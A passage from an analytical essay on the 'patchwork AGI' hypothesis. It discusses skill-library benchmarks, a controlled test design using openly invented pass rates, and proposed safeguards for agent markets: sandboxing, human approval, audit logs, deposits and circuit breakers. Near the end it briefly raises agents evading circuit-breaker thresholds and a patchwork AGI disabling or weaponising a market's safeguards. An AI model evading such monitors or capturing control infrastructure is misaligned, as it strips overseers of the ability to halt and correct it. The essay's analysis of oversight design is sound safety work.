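The argument for the patchwork AGI hypothesis is also partly economic. A leading model costs too much for most tasks, so businesses will keep using cheaper, specialised agents where those are good enough. The cost gap between DeepSeek and GPT-5.5 in SkillsBench's rerun supports this. Lower costs explain why a mixed population of agents would persist, but they are not evidence that the population could do anything the expensive agent could not.

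### What better models do with a library

A better model can also get more out of a library, although the case for models depends on the two competing. GPT-5.5, for example, gained more than Qwen3.5-27B from the same skills in every harness that Cheng and colleagues tested.

The evidence that better models write better skills is weaker. GPT-6 Luna wrote better skills in the Skill∞ experiment than earlier models had in SkillsBench, but it also had practice tasks and test results to learn from. A fair test would give an older and a newer model the same feedback, then have a third model use the skills each wrote.

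Long time horizons may also overstate what models can do without local knowledge. Lee points out that METR's tasks are self-contained and easy to check, while real work depends on other people and its goals can change. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that internal data from OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks in real work than the benchmarks suggest. At an 80% success rate, OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on METR's chart predicted. Skills could help if part of the problem is that agents do not know how a particular workplace operates, but the data fit equally well with weaknesses that no written procedure can fix.

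The rapid progress of models also supports the single-agent view less clearly than it first appears to. Drexler expected AI to improve through automated research and development, with many systems doing different parts of the work. METR's finding about Anthropic fits that expectation, because AI systems there are helping people build their successors. But this happens inside one company with its own tools, and everyone else gets the improvement as a new model, not through a public registry.

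### How anyone would know

Singer and Garzino Demo observe that AI benchmarks score and rank single models. A leaderboard of models would therefore not show an improvement in the skills and tools around them. SkillsBench measures what skills add, but it uses a fixed set for each task, so it does not track how a public library changes over time.

Tomašev and colleagues would look for a network that routinely solves tasks none of its members can solve alone, across enough fields to count as general. They suggest tracking the hardest tasks that the best groups of agents can complete and how often new collaborations produce new kinds of ability. They would also map which agents work together. A stable cluster of a few agents exchanging large amounts of information might be turning into what they call an intelligence core. Since general ability may build up gradually, they recommend watching trends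 as well as thresholds.

A controlled test could separate the three ecosystem claims. It would run the same tasks with an old and a new model, each using saved copies of a registry from two dates. The pass rates below are invented:

| | January library | July library |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January model | 40% | 46% |
| July model | 52% | 57% |

In this example, six months of changes to the library added six points to the older model's score, while upgrading the model and keeping the old library added 12. Another run with no library would measure reach. To test for network ability, the researchers would give the July library to a group of agents and to the group's best member working alone. If the group scored 60% and the best member 57%, the network would have added three points.

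The single agent would need the same computing budget as the group. Otherwise five agents might win only because they had five times as many attempts. Each agent would also need access to all the group's tools, or the test would have the same weakness as the financial-report example.

Live networks are harder to assess than test networks. People can copy, delete and restart agents, and agents can create helpers, so it may be unclear how many members a network has. Nobody chooses the tasks in advance. A company might notice that its agents had solved a difficult problem together without knowing whether one of them could have solved it alone.

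### Safeguards for a network of agents

To keep such a network safe, Tomašev and colleagues propose a market in which agents trade services under enforced rules. The first safeguard is insulation. Agents would work in a sandbox, a controlled environment where every connection to the outside is defined and monitored, and people would approve actions with real-world effects. The researchers concede that insulation makes the market less useful and that a busy network could overwhelm its human reviewers.

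Inside the market, each agent would have a cryptographic identity linked to a legal owner, and a tamper-proof log would record its decisions. Agents would build reputations, and those taking on high-risk work would put up a deposit that they would lose if they caused harm through malice or negligence. Automatic circuit breakers would slow or halt activity when warning signs appeared, such as agents suddenly creating new tools at a faster rate. Agents would also have to meet safety standards before joining, and independent monitors, insurers and regulators would oversee the market.

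Public registries already collect some of the information these safeguards need, and they could collect more:

| Safeguard | What a registry could record | What it would miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identity | The verified publisher and legal owner of each item | Who controls the agents that use it |
| Audit | Every version, its digest and its dependencies | What an agent did with the item |
| Reputation | Test results for each model and harness, and confirmed faults | Failures that nobody noticed or reported |
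| Circuit breakers | How many new and distinct tools appear each day | Private tools, and tools that agents make during a session |
| Detection of an intelligence core | Which items people install together | Which agents pass work to each other |

The last gap is the most serious for the patchwork hypothesis. A registry can record that two companies installed the same skill, but not that their agents have begun to work together. Only the harnesses or the services that carry the agents' messages could record this cooperation, and their logs would contain the same kinds of private information as SkillClaw's pooled sessions.

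Some of the warning signs would also be hard to interpret. Listings on skills.sh jumped early in 2026, partly because the site added skills that already existed. A circuit breaker that counted listings would have halted the network for no good reason. The team points out that a secret threshold would be harder for agents to evade, but keeping it secret would not make the count more meaningful.

One of the proposals, a fee for adding information to a shared database, would suit registries well. An agent would pay more if its addition mostly repeated what was already there, since duplicates make searching worse for everyone. A similar fee on listings could reduce the number of copied skills, but it would have to exempt useful adaptations, such as a hospital's version of the incident-report skill. Tomašev and colleagues accept that redundancy is sometimes worth having.

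Safety could also put honest participants at a disadvantage, because an agent that checks its work carefully is slower and more expensive and may lose business to one that does not. The proposed remedy is a safety certificate that customers would pay extra for, but this works only if they can trust the issuer.

Today's public skills run under much looser conditions, often on users' own computers and without a verified legal owner. To apply the full set of safeguards, operators would have to move OpenClaw and similar agents into controlled markets, which their users might refuse to join.

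A market with central records and the power to stop agents would be worth capturing. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or a patchwork AGI, might disable its safeguards or turn them into weapons. Ruan (2026), in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, takes up their hypothesis but overstates it, saying that they consider a patchwork the more likely route to AGI. He proposes to divide power among three independent branches, one to set the rules for a task, one to carry it out and one to judge the result. His evidence that this would work is a design-level case study, and his own foundation is developing the platform he recommends. Even so, a registry could divide power this way without his technology. OpenClaw's marketplace currently lists skills, gives the final verdict on their safety and decides which to remove. An outside body could take over at least the verdicts.
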